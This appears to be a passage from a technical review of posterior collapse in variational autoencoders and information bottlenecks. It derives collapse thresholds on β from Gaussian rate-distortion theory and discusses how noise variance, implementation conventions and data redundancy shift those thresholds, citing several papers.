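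If the label is a function of the input, the threshold is exactly 1, as in the analysis by Kolchinsky and colleagues. Noise in the labels lowers the threshold. Wu and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the labels at random. A code that names the digit has 0.693 nats about the image but only 0.193 nats about the noisy label, a ratio of 0.28. A code that gives only a faint hint of the digit has a higher ratio, which approaches 0.36, the square of the 0.6 correlation between the true and noisy labels. The curve is therefore steepest at zero, and in theory a network should learn nothing when β is above 0.36.

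The trained networks did no better than guessing when β was above about 0.31, and their accuracy rose sharply below that. Part of the gap may come from the size of the networks. In a separate comparison, encoders with 128 units per layer needed a lower β to start learning than encoders with 512. Wu and colleagues explain that a small network cannot separate the classes fully, which has the same effect as extra noise in the labels.

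Their theory also implies that the easiest part of the data sets the threshold. A large group of typical examples raises it if the model can predict their label confidently and that label is rare elsewhere. The effect shows up on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 20% label noise on average, the same rate as for the digits, their method predicted a threshold of 0.954, which is where the networks began to learn. Most of the wrong labels swapped similar classes, such as cats with dogs or aeroplanes with ships, so the noise hardly affected coarse distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles. This probably explains why the threshold was so much higher than 0.31.

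Networks can also collapse when a useful code is still available. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, compared two ways of training a bottleneck on four image datasets at the same eight values of β. One trained the whole network from scratch with the compression penalty at each β. The other trained a feature extractor once without any penalty, froze it, and then trained only a small compressor and decoder at each β. Average accuracy was 57.3% when the whole network was trained and 65.6% with the frozen extractor. Most of the difference came at strong compression, where the networks trained whole collapsed. This suggests that some of their collapse came from the training rather than the objective, although higher accuracy alone does not prove that the surviving codes had a lower loss.

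### One threshold after another

Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, showed that as β falls, a bottleneck can pass through a series of thresholds, and the code learns to make a new distinction at each one. They also found that the next threshold equals the square of the strongest correlation between a function of the input and a function of the label, given what the code already contains. For the noisy zeros and ones, this rule gives 0.36 again.

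The best codes were computed exactly for a made-up dataset with three inputs and three classes. When β was above 0.484, the code was empty. Between 0.484 and 0.178 it separated one input from the other two, and below 0.178 it separated all three. A further test used four kinds of handwritten digit, with a different amount of label noise for each. As β fell, the networks learned the classes in order from the cleanest labels to the noisiest, although they learned the noisiest class earlier than predicted.

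Wu and Fischer conjecture that a classification problem has fewer thresholds than classes. For CIFAR10 with noisy labels, which has ten classes, their algorithm predicted nine thresholds. Several of these matched visible jumps in the trained networks, but the algorithm seems to have missed some of the jumps at low β.

In a VAE, these thresholds correspond to partial collapse. As β rises, the code should lose information in order of how much distortion it saves per nat, starting with the least. Wu and Fischer expect their approach to carry over to the β-VAE but did not test it there. Their formula would need to change because it depends only on the data, whereas a VAE's thresholds also depend on the decoder. In the example with black and white images, changing the decoder moved the threshold from 100 to 1.

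## Gaussian models in which the collapse point can be calculated

When the data are Gaussian and the decoder is Gaussian with a fixed noise variance σ², we can calculate the steepness of the rate-distortion curve at zero rate. This gives a separate collapse point for each direction in which the data vary. For a trained neural network, nobody can write down the curve to find this steepness.

### The rate of one principal direction

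The principal directions of Gaussian data are perpendicular axes along which the coordinates are independent. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, which is the variance along it. Squared errors add across directions, so the loss splits into a separate problem for each direction.

Without a code, the best reconstruction along a direction is the average, which leaves a squared error of λ. Classical rate-distortion theory gives the lowest error that R nats of code allow, which is λe^(−2R). About 0.35 nats halve the error. The distortion is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so the direction contributes

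(λ/2σ²) e^(−2R) + βR

to the loss. The derivative of this expression with respect to R is β − (λ/σ²)e^(−2R). At R = 0 it equals β − λ/σ², and it increases with R. If λ is at most βσ², the derivative is never negative, and the best rate is zero. If λ is larger than βσ², the loss falls until the derivative reaches zero, at

R = ½ ln(λ/(βσ²))

The direction therefore collapses when β reaches λ/σ², which is the steepness of its curve at zero rate.

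A VAE with a linear encoder and decoder achieves this optimum. Its encoder noise has variance s² = βσ²/λ, and the encoder mean has variance 1 − s² across the data. The distribution of codes over the whole dataset is then a standard Gaussian, which matches the prior, so the KL term equals the mutual information between the data and the code. Deeper networks cannot do better on Gaussian data with this decoder noise, because the classical limit applies to every code.

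Suppose σ² = 1 and the data have three principal directions with variances 8, 2 and 0.5. The table gives the best rates, in nats, and the total squared error.

| β | Rate, variance 8 | Rate, variance 2 | Rate, variance 0.5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |

The weakest direction is unused even at β = 1, in an ordinary VAE. From β = 8 the code is empty.

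At β = 4, the strongest direction keeps 0.35 nats, which reduce the distortion by 2 nats and add 1.39 to the penalty. Keeping a full nat would be worse than keeping none, because it would reduce the distortion by only 3.46 and add 4 to the penalty. The direction survives because the first small amount of information reduces the distortion at a rate of 8 nats per nat.

The rate falls smoothly to zero as β approaches the collapse point, but its slope jumps there from −1/(2β) to 0. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* is named for this kind of break. A direction just short of its collapse point can look collapsed because its rate is already small. For the direction with variance 8, the rate at β = 7.5 is only 0.03 nats. The variance of the encoder mean is 1 − βσ²/λ, so the 0.01 rule for active units misclassifies a direction only when β is within 1% of the collapse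 point.

### Reverse water-filling and the Gaussian bottleneck

Each direction that the code uses has squared error βσ², however large its variance was, and each unused direction keeps its full variance as error. Information theorists call this pattern reverse water-filling. The variances are pictured as columns standing in water of depth βσ², and the code describes only the part of each column above the surface. Raising β raises the water. At β = 4 in the example, the water covers the two shorter columns.

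In *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2005), Chechik, Globerson and colleagues found a similar sequence of thresholds in the bottleneck itself. When the input X and target Y are jointly Gaussian, the best code is a noisy linear projection of X. Their β multiplies the prediction term, so β here is the reciprocal of theirs. Each direction enters the code when β falls below the share of its variance that Y explains. These directions diagonalise the relationship between X and Y and need not be the principal directions of X.

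In one example, Y explains 90%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the variance along four directions. The code is empty when β is above 0.9, has one dimension when β is between 0.9 and 0.5, and has all four when β is below 0.1. As β falls, each new dimension starts at zero strength, so the information grows smoothly while the number of dimensions jumps. The share of variance explained is a squared correlation, so these thresholds follow the rule Wu and Fischer later found for classifiers.

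These thresholds cannot exceed 1, and rescaling X does not change them, whereas a VAE's threshold, λ/σ², can take any positive value. For example, let Y be X plus noise of variance 1. In a direction where X has variance 8, Y explains 8/9 of the variance, so the bottleneck drops the direction at β = 0.89. A VAE with σ² = 1 keeps it until β = 8, because without a code its decoder would have to model a variance of 8 with a noise variance of 1, which fits the data very poorly.

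### The threshold in linear VAEs

*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) proves the threshold for VAEs whose encoder mean and decoder reconstruction are linear functions. The proof does not require Gaussian data, because the loss of such a model depends on the data only through means, variances and covariances. It also covers models that predict a target other than the input. In a VAE, a direction survives exactly when its eigenvalue λ exceeds βσ². Collapse is complete when no eigenvalue exceeds βσ², and partial when only some do.

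With a standard Gaussian prior, the optimal decoder multiplies the code for a surviving direction by √(λ − βσ²), so a larger β removes weak directions and also shrinks the output along strong ones. In the example, the data have a variance of λ = 8 along the strongest direction, and the decoder noise has a variance of σ² = 1. The decoder's output along this direction has a variance of 7 at β = 1 and 4 at β = 4, which the noise raises to 8 and 5. The generated data therefore have the right spread along this direction in the ordinary VAE (β = 1) but too little in the β-VAE.

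A code with too few dimensions also drops the weakest directions, but it does not shrink the others any further. Statisticians call this hard thresholding, and they call it soft thresholding when the remaining directions shrink too. Wang and Ziyin think partial collapse may be useful because dropping weak directions can remove noise, but they advise avoiding complete collapse.

Neither the variance of the prior nor a bad local minimum explains collapse in this model. Changing the prior's variance does not move the threshold, because the encoder can rescale its codes and the decoder can undo the change. The state with all weights at zero is a local minimum of the loss only when it is also the global minimum, so training cannot get stuck at an empty code while a better one exists. Wang and Ziyin's analysis shows this second result with the encoder noise fixed at the prior's value.

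One item in their list of practical advice mistakenly equates a larger β with less decoder noise. β and σ² appear in the theorem only as the product βσ², so raising β has the same effect on the threshold as raising the noise variance.

Wang and Ziyin had also concluded that a learned encoder variance does not cause collapse, since fixing it leaves the threshold unchanged. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023) corrected this in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, showing that learning the variance does affect whether individual code dimensions collapse. Suppose the code has two dimensions but only one principal direction is worth encoding. If both dimensions have the same fixed noise, the model can split the signal between them without increasing the loss, and neither dimension is empty. If the model learns a separate variance for each dimension, the best solution puts the whole signal in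 one and leaves the other at the prior. The water level determines how many directions the code describes, and learning the variances assigns each of those directions to a single dimension.

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition* derives the same threshold with a method that allows nonlinear networks. It starts from the collapsed state and checks whether any small change to the encoder or decoder lowers the loss. For Gaussian data, the collapsed state is stable once βσ² exceeds the largest eigenvalue, and checking linear changes is enough to determine this. Stability does not guarantee that the collapsed state is the best solution, since for non-Gaussian data a much better code may exist far from it.

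### Collapse in the likelihood itself

The calculation so far suggests that the KL term causes collapse. Lucas and colleagues dispute this in *Don't Blame the ELBO!* with an argument based on a model that has no encoder and no KL term.

Probabilistic principal component analysis, or pPCA, generates each data point by multiplying a standard Gaussian code by a matrix W and adding Gaussian noise of variance σ². A VAE with a linear decoder generates data the same way. Because every distribution in the model is Gaussian, one can compute the exact likelihood and maximise it directly.

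Along one principal direction, the model's variance is the square of the decoder weight plus σ². If the data's variance λ is larger than σ², the likelihood is highest when the squared weight equals λ − σ². If λ is smaller than σ², the noise alone already has more variance than the data, so the best weight is zero and that part of the code is unused. In the example, this happens to the direction with variance 0.5. The threshold is λ = σ², which is the VAE's threshold at β = 1.

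Lucas and colleagues proved that the ELBO of a linear VAE and the likelihood of pPCA have the same global maximum. The true posterior in pPCA is Gaussian, and for the right choice of W its dimensions are independent, so the VAE's encoder can match it exactly and the bound equals the likelihood. Rotating the code does not change the likelihood, so pPCA identifies only the space that the principal directions span, while the linear VAE recovers the individual directions when their variances differ.

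They also proved that the ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the likelihood. A local maximum is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. If the columns of W are perpendicular, the encoder at any stationary point matches the true posterior, so the ELBO again equals the likelihood. If the columns are not perpendicular, rotating the code slightly towards perpendicular columns doesn't change the likelihood but lets the encoder match the posterior more closely. This raises the ELBO, so the starting point was not a maximum. Any collapse in a linear VAE at β = 1 is therefore already present in the likelihood.

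The second proof requires a linear encoder. With a nonlinear encoder and a linear decoder, the global maximum stays the same, but new local maxima may appear.

The noise variance σ² determines whether a collapsed solution is stable. If σ² is fixed, an unused column of W stays unused only when every direction the model has left out has variance below σ², in which case the column should be empty under the threshold rule. If the model learns σ², it can usually leave the collapsed solution by lowering σ² and encoding another direction at the same time.

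Lucas and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They fixed σ² at the best value for a 50-dimensional code and then added more principal components. The likelihood improved at first, but fell beyond about 200 components. The best σ² for 50 dimensions is the average variance of the directions left out, so the next directions have more variance than σ² and the later ones have less.

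### What the objection changes

With a Gaussian decoder and a fixed σ², the loss is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus βR, plus a constant. Multiplying it by σ² gives half the squared error plus βσ²R, plus a constant, so the best encoder and decoder weights depend only on the product βσ². Lucas and colleagues note that for any β, some choice of σ² and learning rate gives identical updates to the network weights.

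A β-VAE with β = 4 and σ² = 1 thus has the same best weights as an ordinary VAE with σ² = 4. For a linear model, these weights also maximise the likelihood when the noise variance is set to 4. In this sense, raising the KL weight is equivalent to assuming that the data are noisier.

Collapse in linear VAEs is not a side effect of replacing the likelihood with a bound, because the likelihood has the same empty directions. For the same reason, deleting the KL term would not recover the solution that the likelihood favours. β can still be read as the weight on each nat of KL. The threshold λ/σ² still holds, and a heavier KL weight still moves the model towards it. The KL and likelihood accounts give the same threshold because they describe the same term on different scales.

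A model can learn its noise variance σ² from the data, but someone still has to choose its KL weight β. The Gaussian likelihood includes a normalising term that grows with ln σ², so a very large noise variance raises the loss and the data can determine a best value. The loss has no matching term for β. Because the rate is never negative, choosing β to minimise the loss would always give β = 0.

### The check in deep networks

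Lucas and colleagues then trained VAEs with nonlinear networks on a real-valued version of the handwritten digits. They used a 200-dimensional code and a KL threshold of 0.01 nats for counting a dimension as collapsed. Each figure is an average over five runs with β = 1.

| Fixed σ² | Collapsed dimensions | KL term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9% | 28.8 |
| 3 | 76.8% | 58.5 |
| 1 | 27.4% | 125.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 179.3 |
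| 0.1 | 3.3% | 368.7 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 560.9 |

The trend matches the linear model's prediction. Setting σ² = 1, the default in many public implementations, left more than a quarter of the dimensions unused.

Training with a high noise variance also did lasting damage. After training with σ² = 10, Lucas and colleagues held the networks fixed and tuned only σ², which raised the ELBO on the training images from −1450 to −1098 nats. A model that learned σ² from the start, beginning at 3, reached −1005. The remaining gap of about 94 nats per image reflects what the first model's networks had failed to learn at the higher noise.

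The linear theory was less successful when the model learned σ². According to the theory, collapsed solutions are then no longer local maxima, so the starting value of σ² should not matter. For ten starting values between 0.001 and 30, the final σ² lay between 1.18 and 1.48, but the share of collapsed dimensions ranged from 17% (starting at 0.003 and ending at 1.19) to 74% (starting at 10 and ending at 1.32). Lucas and colleagues suggest that deep networks have local optima that the linear model lacks.

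Results on photographs of celebrities, with a 500-dimensional code, were more irregular. With fixed noise, the share of collapsed dimensions was 81% at σ² = 10, 3% at 1, 75% at 0.3, 33% at 0.1, and zero at 0.03 and below. In the linear model, lowering the noise variance does not raise this share from 3% to 75%, so something about the training must have contributed.

### When the model learns one noise variance

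Lucas and colleagues concluded that a model has to learn σ² to use its whole code. Wang and Ziyin worked out what happens in a linear VAE when it does, for any β. They found that collapse is complete when β is at least

largest eigenvalue / average eigenvalue

For variances of 8, 2 and 0.5, the average is 3.5, so the code carries no information about the input once β reaches 2.29. With the noise fixed at 1, this did not happen until β reached 8.

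Learning σ² makes collapse happen at a smaller β in this case because the noise variance rises along with β. Suppose the code has two dimensions. At β = 1, the model encodes the two strongest directions and sets σ² to 0.5, the variance of the direction it leaves out, so the water level βσ² is 0.5. At β = 2, it encodes only the strongest direction. The other two add to the unexplained error, which raises the best σ² to 2.5 and the water level to 5, ten times its value at β = 1. At β = 2.29, the noise variance reaches 3.5 and the water level reaches 8, which covers the last encoded direction.

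The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the average lies between 1 and the number of data dimensions. It equals 1 when the data vary equally in every direction. In that case, the original VAE, with β = 1, collapses completely even though it learns its noise variance σ². Wang and Ziyin conclude that learning σ² does not by itself prevent collapse, and that only β < 1 prevents complete collapse for every dataset.

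If the KL weight is below 1 and the code has as many dimensions as the data have directions with nonzero variance, the model can keep lowering the noise variance σ² towards zero while reconstructing ever more exactly, so the loss has no minimum.

The equal-variance case is extreme, and Lucas and colleagues had set such cases aside. Collapse also does not reduce the likelihood there, because Gaussian noise of the right variance fits the data perfectly and a code cannot improve the fit.

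### When the model learns the full noise covariance

In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) conclude that every β above 1 leads to an empty code in their linear Gaussian model, whatever the variances of the data. This seems to contradict the λ/σ² threshold.

The difference is in the decoder noise. Wang and Ziyin's decoder has the same noise variance in every direction. The decoder of Vu and colleagues learns a full covariance matrix, so its noise can have different variances in different directions and be correlated across the observed variables. In their collapsed solution, this matrix equals the covariance of the data. The decoder ignores the code and still reproduces the data distribution exactly, because a Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance.

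The calculation for one direction shows why its variance λ does not affect the collapse point. After R nats of code, the remaining error is λe^(−2R), and the decoder can set its noise variance along that direction to this value. The distortion is then ½ ln(2πeλ) − R. Each nat of code reduces the distortion by one nat for any λ, so the direction contributes a constant plus (β − 1)R to the loss. This is the ideal case from the previous section, where collapse occurs at any β above 1.

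The two results therefore agree once one specifies the decoder. For data with variances of 8, 2 and 0.5, the code becomes empty at β = 8 if the noise variance is fixed at 1, at β = 2.29 if the model learns a single noise variance, and just above β = 1 if it learns the full noise covariance. The threshold falls because the code can improve the likelihood less when the decoder's noise describes more of the data's spread.

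Vu and colleagues prove their result by following an iterative procedure that updates the encoder and decoder in turn. The encoder's weights shrink by roughly a factor of β at each step. At β = 2 they fall about a thousandfold in ten steps, while at β = 1.01 they take about 70 steps to halve. A model with β slightly above the threshold could therefore still have an informative code if it has not finished training.

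To check the theorem, they simulated data with 100 observed variables generated from 5 underlying factors, and used a 10-dimensional code. For each setting, they ran 50 trials from random starting points, once with the iterative procedure and once with AdamW, a standard gradient-based training algorithm. With either method, the measured link between the code and the factors vanished when β was above 1. This matches the theorem in a model that satisfies its assumptions, including the learned covariance.

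One proposed change to the loss adds a second penalty, the squared reconstruction error multiplied by a new weight, here called k. The decoder cannot reduce this penalty by widening its noise. In the simulation, the code kept its information about the factors even at β = 32 when k was positive.

The calculation for one direction shows how much protection the penalty gives. The direction's contribution becomes (β − 1)R + kλe^(−2R), apart from a constant, so the direction survives as long as

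β < 1 + 2kλ

Setting k = 1/(2σ²) turns the right-hand side into 1 + λ/σ², which is the fixed-noise threshold plus one. The penalty restores a fixed weight on squared error, so the threshold again depends on the variance of the data. Collapse still occurs, but at a higher β. At β = 32, a direction with variance 8 would need k above 1.94 to avoid collapse.

Vu and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on three image datasets with known underlying factors, two synthetic and one of real photographs. The code had 15 dimensions, and β ranged from 1 to 256. Disentanglement scores peaked at intermediate values of β and declined gradually at larger ones, with no sudden loss just above 1. The theorem's threshold of 1 does not apply to these decoders, which give each pixel its own probability and have no noise covariance to learn. The researchers trained each model for 150,000 steps without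 the extra penalty, then for 50,000 with it. At large β, the penalty improved both the reconstructions and the disentanglement scores.

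## Why the same KL weight is mild for some data and severe for others

For Gaussian data and a fixed decoder noise variance σ², a principal direction with variance λ stays in the code until β reaches λ/σ². When many features are correlated, they can share one direction whose variance is much larger than that of any single feature. Two datasets with the same number of features and the same variance per feature can therefore lose their codes at values of β that differ by a factor of a thousand.

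Suppose one factor, such as the brightness of a lamp, shifts n features by the same amount, and the factor has variance v. The features move together along a single principal direction, and the variance along it is the sum of their variances, nv. The factor stays in the code up to

β = nv/σ²

With n = 1,000, v = 0.01 and σ² = 1, the limit is 10. If the 1,000 features instead vary independently, each with variance 0.01, the total variance is still 10, but no direction has a variance above 0.01, so every feature drops out at β = 0.01.

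The two datasets differ in how much information the code needs per feature. When the lamp explains all the features, cutting the total squared error from 10 to 1 takes ½ ln 10, or 1.15 nats, because each nat about the lamp improves all 1,000 reconstructed features. When the features are independent, each needs its own 1.15 nats, or 1,151 in total. The distortion falls by 4.5 nats in both cases. At β = 1, the lamp code lowers the loss by 3.35 nats, and the code for independent features raises it by about 1,147.

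Even weak redundancy has a large effect. If every pair of the 1,000 features has a correlation of 0.1, the strongest direction has variance 0.01 × (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 1.01. Its limit is about 100 times higher than for independent features, while the other 999 directions have limits of 0.009.

The same holds for decoders that give each pixel a probability. In the earlier example of 100 identical black or white pixels, the code survived up to β = 100. If the pixels were independent fair coin tosses, each nat of code would reduce distortion by exactly one nat, and the code would survive only up to β = 1.

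### Units, sums and averages

With σ² fixed, the limit λ/σ² also depends on the units of the data. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies every variance, and therefore the limit, by 100. Storing pixels on a scale from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 raises the limit fourfold, and recording a joint angle in degrees instead of radians raises it about 3,300-fold. Rescaling each feature separately, for example to unit variance, can also change the principal directions and the order in which the code loses them.

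How the software computes the loss matters just as much. Many implementations have no explicit σ² and simply add up the squared errors. As Kim and Lee (2024), in *Beta-Sigma VAE*, point out, a decoder that outputs only a mean then implies σ² = ½, because the Gaussian distortion is the squared error divided by 2σ². Other implementations average the squared error over the features. Dividing by n is the same as setting σ² = n/2, which divides the limit by n. Some also average the KL term over the code dimensions, which raises the limit again. For the two datasets above and a code with 10 dimensions, the limits are:

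| Reconstruction term | Implied σ² | Limit, shared factor | Limit, independent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the summed squared error | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Summed squared error | ½ | 20 | 0.02 |
| Mean squared error | 500 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Mean squared error, KL averaged over 10 dimensions | 50 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |

At β = 1, the code includes the lamp under the first two conventions but not under the last two. The robot policies that Kang tested average their reconstruction error over 1,400 numbers, so their KL weight is far more severe than it looks.

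Averaging the squared error over the features also makes the limit depend on the fraction of them that a factor shifts, rather than on their number. If a factor with variance v shifts k of the n features, the limit is 2vk/n. The brightness of a lamp that lights the whole picture therefore has the same limit at any image resolution. A factor with the same variance that changes only an object filling 1% of the picture has a limit 100 times lower.

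*Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine, 2020) observes that common implementations average both terms of the loss, which works badly when the data and the code differ greatly in size. The error is easy to miss because tuning β by hand compensates for it. The paper also gets a constant wrong. It writes the β-VAE loss with half the squared error and equates it to an ordinary VAE with σ² = β/2, but that loss corresponds to σ² = β. The value β/2 is correct for the loss with the full squared error.

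*Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* (2020) states that, with plain squared error, a VAE adds noise with a variance of about β/2 to the data it encodes. This should be well below the variance of the data. The noise variance is the water level βσ² of the Gaussian model, with σ² = ½. At β = 4 it is 2, which is below the variance of 10 along the lamp's direction but above the variance of 0.01 for each independent feature.

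Kim and Lee conclude that nobody can reproduce a study that reports β unless it also provides the noise variance or the code. They add that researchers often choose the variance arbitrarily when computing likelihoods, so reported log-likelihoods can range from minus a million to plus a million for models whose images look about equally good.

Learning σ² removes the dependence on units. The best single σ² is the mean squared error, and substituting it turns the distortion into (n/2) ln(mean squared error), plus a constant. Multiplying the data by 10 then adds n ln 10 to every model's loss, so the best model stays the same. Rybkin and colleagues recomputed σ² this way at each training step and found the best sample quality at β = 1. Kim and Lee also learned σ² but kept β as a separate setting.

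Redundancy still matters after this change. In Wang and Ziyin's analysis, a linear VAE that learns σ² collapses when β reaches the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the average eigenvalue. The model stops encoding the lamp only at β = 1,000, but stops encoding the independent features at β = 1.

### Normalising β by the size of the data and the code

Higgins and colleagues proposed a correction for size when they introduced the β-VAE. Let N be the number of input features and M the number of code dimensions. Dividing the loss by N turns the distortion into an average per feature. Writing the KL term as M times its average per dimension then gives that average the weight

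β_norm = βM/N

They used this number to compare models of different sizes. Applied to their four datasets, it gives the following values.

| Dataset | β | N | M | β_norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D shapes | 4 | 4,096 | 10 | 0.010 |
| Chairs | 5 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.039 |
| Faces | 20 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.16 |
| Photographs of celebrities | 250 | 12,288 | 32 | 0.65 |

The largest β is about 63 times the smallest, and the largest β_norm is about 67 times the smallest, so the correction does not narrow the spread across the four settings. Part of the remaining spread may come from the decoders. The model for the photographs used a Gaussian decoder, whose noise variance the paper does not give, and the models for the other three settings output a probability for each pixel. It is therefore hard to judge from the value of 250 how severe the penalty was.

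Higgins and colleagues also varied β and the code size together on the 2D shapes, with a fixed architecture. They scored each model by how accurately a simple classifier could use differences between codes to tell which property a set of image pairs had in common. For each code size, the score rose and then fell as β increased. At low β the code had spare capacity and mixed several properties in one dimension. At high β it had too little capacity for all the properties and also mixed them. With 10 code dimensions, the score was 99.2% at β = 4 and 61.6% at β = 1, although later researchers have found the near-perfect score very hard to reproduce.

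Higgins et al. concluded that larger codes need a higher β. Their evidence is a plot of the best β_norm against code size M, but β_norm contains M as a factor. Even if the best β were the same for every code size, the best β_norm would rise in proportion to M, so a rising β_norm does not show by itself that β should rise.

The Gaussian model gives no reason for β to depend on M, the number of latent dimensions. An unused dimension has a KL of zero, so adding more leaves the loss unchanged. Each extra nat of KL adds β to the loss, however many dimensions there are. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) nevertheless scales β down as the code grows, on the grounds that the total KL grows with the number of dimensions and so penalises larger codes more heavily. This keeps βM constant, which is Higgins and colleagues' rule for data of a fixed size.

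In the earlier example, the variances are 8, 2 and 0.5, and σ² = 1. With three code dimensions and β = 4, the model encodes only the strongest direction, at 0.35 nats. With 12 dimensions, the rule lowers β to 1, and the model encodes two directions at a total of 1.39 nats. The data are the same, and at β = 4 the nine extra dimensions would have stayed empty and added nothing to the KL term. The second model encodes more because its penalty per nat is a quarter as large. The rule makes more sense when a researcher wants every dimension to carry some information, but then it is a choice about the desired code and does not make the penalty equal.

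Dividing by N is right in one case, when each pixel is replaced with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels. N and all the nonzero eigenvalues rise fourfold, so the limit on β does too, and the limit on β_norm stays the same. But if the lamp example gains 3,000 features that never change, such as a blank border around the picture, N rises to 4,000 while the limit on β stays at 10. A researcher who had been using β = 4 and held β_norm constant would raise β to 16, and the code would collapse. For a given β, the formula also gives the same β_norm for the lamp and the 1,000 independent features, since N and M are the same for both.

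### Features that are usually zero

Variance gives the exact limit for Gaussian data, but with other data a model can keep a code at a higher β. For example, a feature that is 0 with probability 0.95 and a or −a with probability 0.025 each has variance 0.05a², so its variance limit is β = 0.05a²/σ². The figures that follow are calculated for this example, not measured in experiments. The first ones are for an encoder, prior and decoder that can take any form.

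A code that records the value exactly has a rate equal to the feature's entropy. A zero costs −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats, and a nonzero value costs −ln 0.025, or 3.69 nats, which averages to 0.233 nats. The code removes the whole squared error, so it saves 0.05a²/(2σ²) nats of distortion. Dividing the saving by the rate gives

β = 0.107a²/σ²

which is about 2.1 times the variance limit. With a = 10 and σ² = 1, the variance limit is 5 and the exact code pays for itself up to β = 10.7. At β = 8, the empty code has a loss of 2.5 and the exact code has a loss of 1.87.

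A code that reports only a small random share of the nonzero values reduces error even more per nat, and it lowers the total loss at KL weights up to about 2.7 times the variance limit. The advantage over the variance limit grows as nonzero values become rarer. If the feature is nonzero one time in a hundred, the exact code lowers the loss at weights up to 7.9 times the variance limit. A rare large deviation produces a large error, but recording it takes few nats on average because the feature is zero the rest of the time.

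Among all distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian is the hardest to compress under squared error, which is a standard result of rate-distortion theory. With ideal networks, full collapse therefore cannot be the best solution for any data distribution when β is below the variance limit λ/σ², where λ is the largest eigenvalue.

An ordinary VAE, with its Gaussian encoder and prior, cannot reach the ideal rate, but it can still avoid collapse at KL weights above the variance limit. Suppose the encoder returns the prior for a zero, and Gaussians with means of 3.5 and −3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for the two nonzero values. The KL is then 6.6 nats for a nonzero value and zero otherwise, so the rate, which is the average over the data, is 0.33 nats. The decoder can remove only about 90% of the squared error, because a few of the codes drawn for zeros look like codes for nonzero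 values. Using the code therefore lowers the loss for KL weights up to roughly 1.35 times the variance limit.

As in the earlier example of a non-convex curve, training that starts from an empty code may not find such a code, even at a β where a network that starts with an informative code could keep it.

### Which factors enter the code first

Factors such as position and size differ greatly in how many pixels of an image they change. Burgess and colleagues tested whether this determines the order in which a model encodes them. They used the 2D shapes, which are white hearts, ovals and squares on a black background that vary in position, scale and rotation. Their model received the true factors directly and learned how much to scale each one and how much noise to add to it, so the KL term of each factor measured how much capacity the model had given it.

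They set a target C for the total KL and penalised any departure from it with a weight of 1,000, instead of fixing β. They raised C steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. On a convex rate-distortion curve, raising the allowed rate moves a model along the same path as lowering β.

Below 5 nats, the model encoded only horizontal and vertical position, with equal capacity for each, and the reconstructions were blurry blobs in the right places. It began to encode scale at about 6 nats. The reconstructions had the right size at 7.3 nats, the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8. Each factor received no capacity until its own starting point, as the Gaussian model predicts for directions of different variance.

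Burgess and colleagues explain this order by how much each nat reduces reconstruction error. If a shape is a few pixels out of place, almost all its pixels are wrong, so the first nats about position reduce the error most. Each further nat about position reduces it less, until a nat about scale helps more than another about position. Identifying one of the dataset's 737,280 images takes ln 737,280, or 13.5 nats, so when the KL is 23.8 nats, at least 10 of them must come from mismatch between the prior and the distribution of codes over the whole dataset.

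Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, argue that the order in which factors enter can be predicted without training a model. For each factor, they take pairs of images that differ only in that factor and average the pixel error between them. Factors with a larger average should enter first. For the 2D shapes, the averages for horizontal and vertical position are almost equal, at 0.058 and 0.057, which fits the equal capacities that Burgess and colleagues observed. The average does not account for how many nats a factor needs, so it is a rougher guide than the saving per nat.

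They also built a dataset that removes the usual advantage of position. Each image has a red, a green and a blue square of 8 × 8 pixels, each in one of 64 non-overlapping cells. Moving a square to a neighbouring cell changes as many pixels as moving it across the image. With pixel values of 0 or 1, the images vary in 189 directions, each with variance 1, so a linear model trained with plain squared error would lose all of them at once at β = 2.

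Michlo and colleagues found that β-VAEs needed much smaller values of β on this dataset than on the standard ones, and that even the best models scored very poorly on disentanglement. When they moved the cells closer together, so that squares in neighbouring positions overlapped, the scores improved. This is what we would expect if overlap concentrates the variance in fewer directions, although their experiments measured disentanglement, not the point of collapse.

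None of these measures depends on whether a factor matters to the user. Xiao and Bamler (2023) note in *Trading Information between Latents in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders* that information theory separates relevant from redundant information only by quantity, not by which feature of the data it describes. A traffic light that covers 20 pixels of a street photograph has a low limit even if it is all a driver needs to see. Higgins and colleagues saw this effect in their own models, which tended to lose the factors that change only a few pixels when β was higher.

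Xiao and Bamler's remedy for VAEs with several layers of codes, where each layer refines the one before, is to give each layer its own β. On photographs of house numbers, the best settings for reconstruction, learning useful codes and generating images all differed, and none used the same β for both layers. Separate weights control how much information each layer holds, but the user still has to arrange for the important features to end up in a particular layer.

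### Changing what counts as an error

Changing the reconstruction loss can also change the limit for a particular feature. Michlo and colleagues did this for their coloured squares by keeping the pixel error and adding a second error, computed after blurring both images with a filter 63 pixels wide. Two blurred squares overlap wherever they are, and they overlap more when they are close. The disentanglement scores rose sharply on the same dataset.

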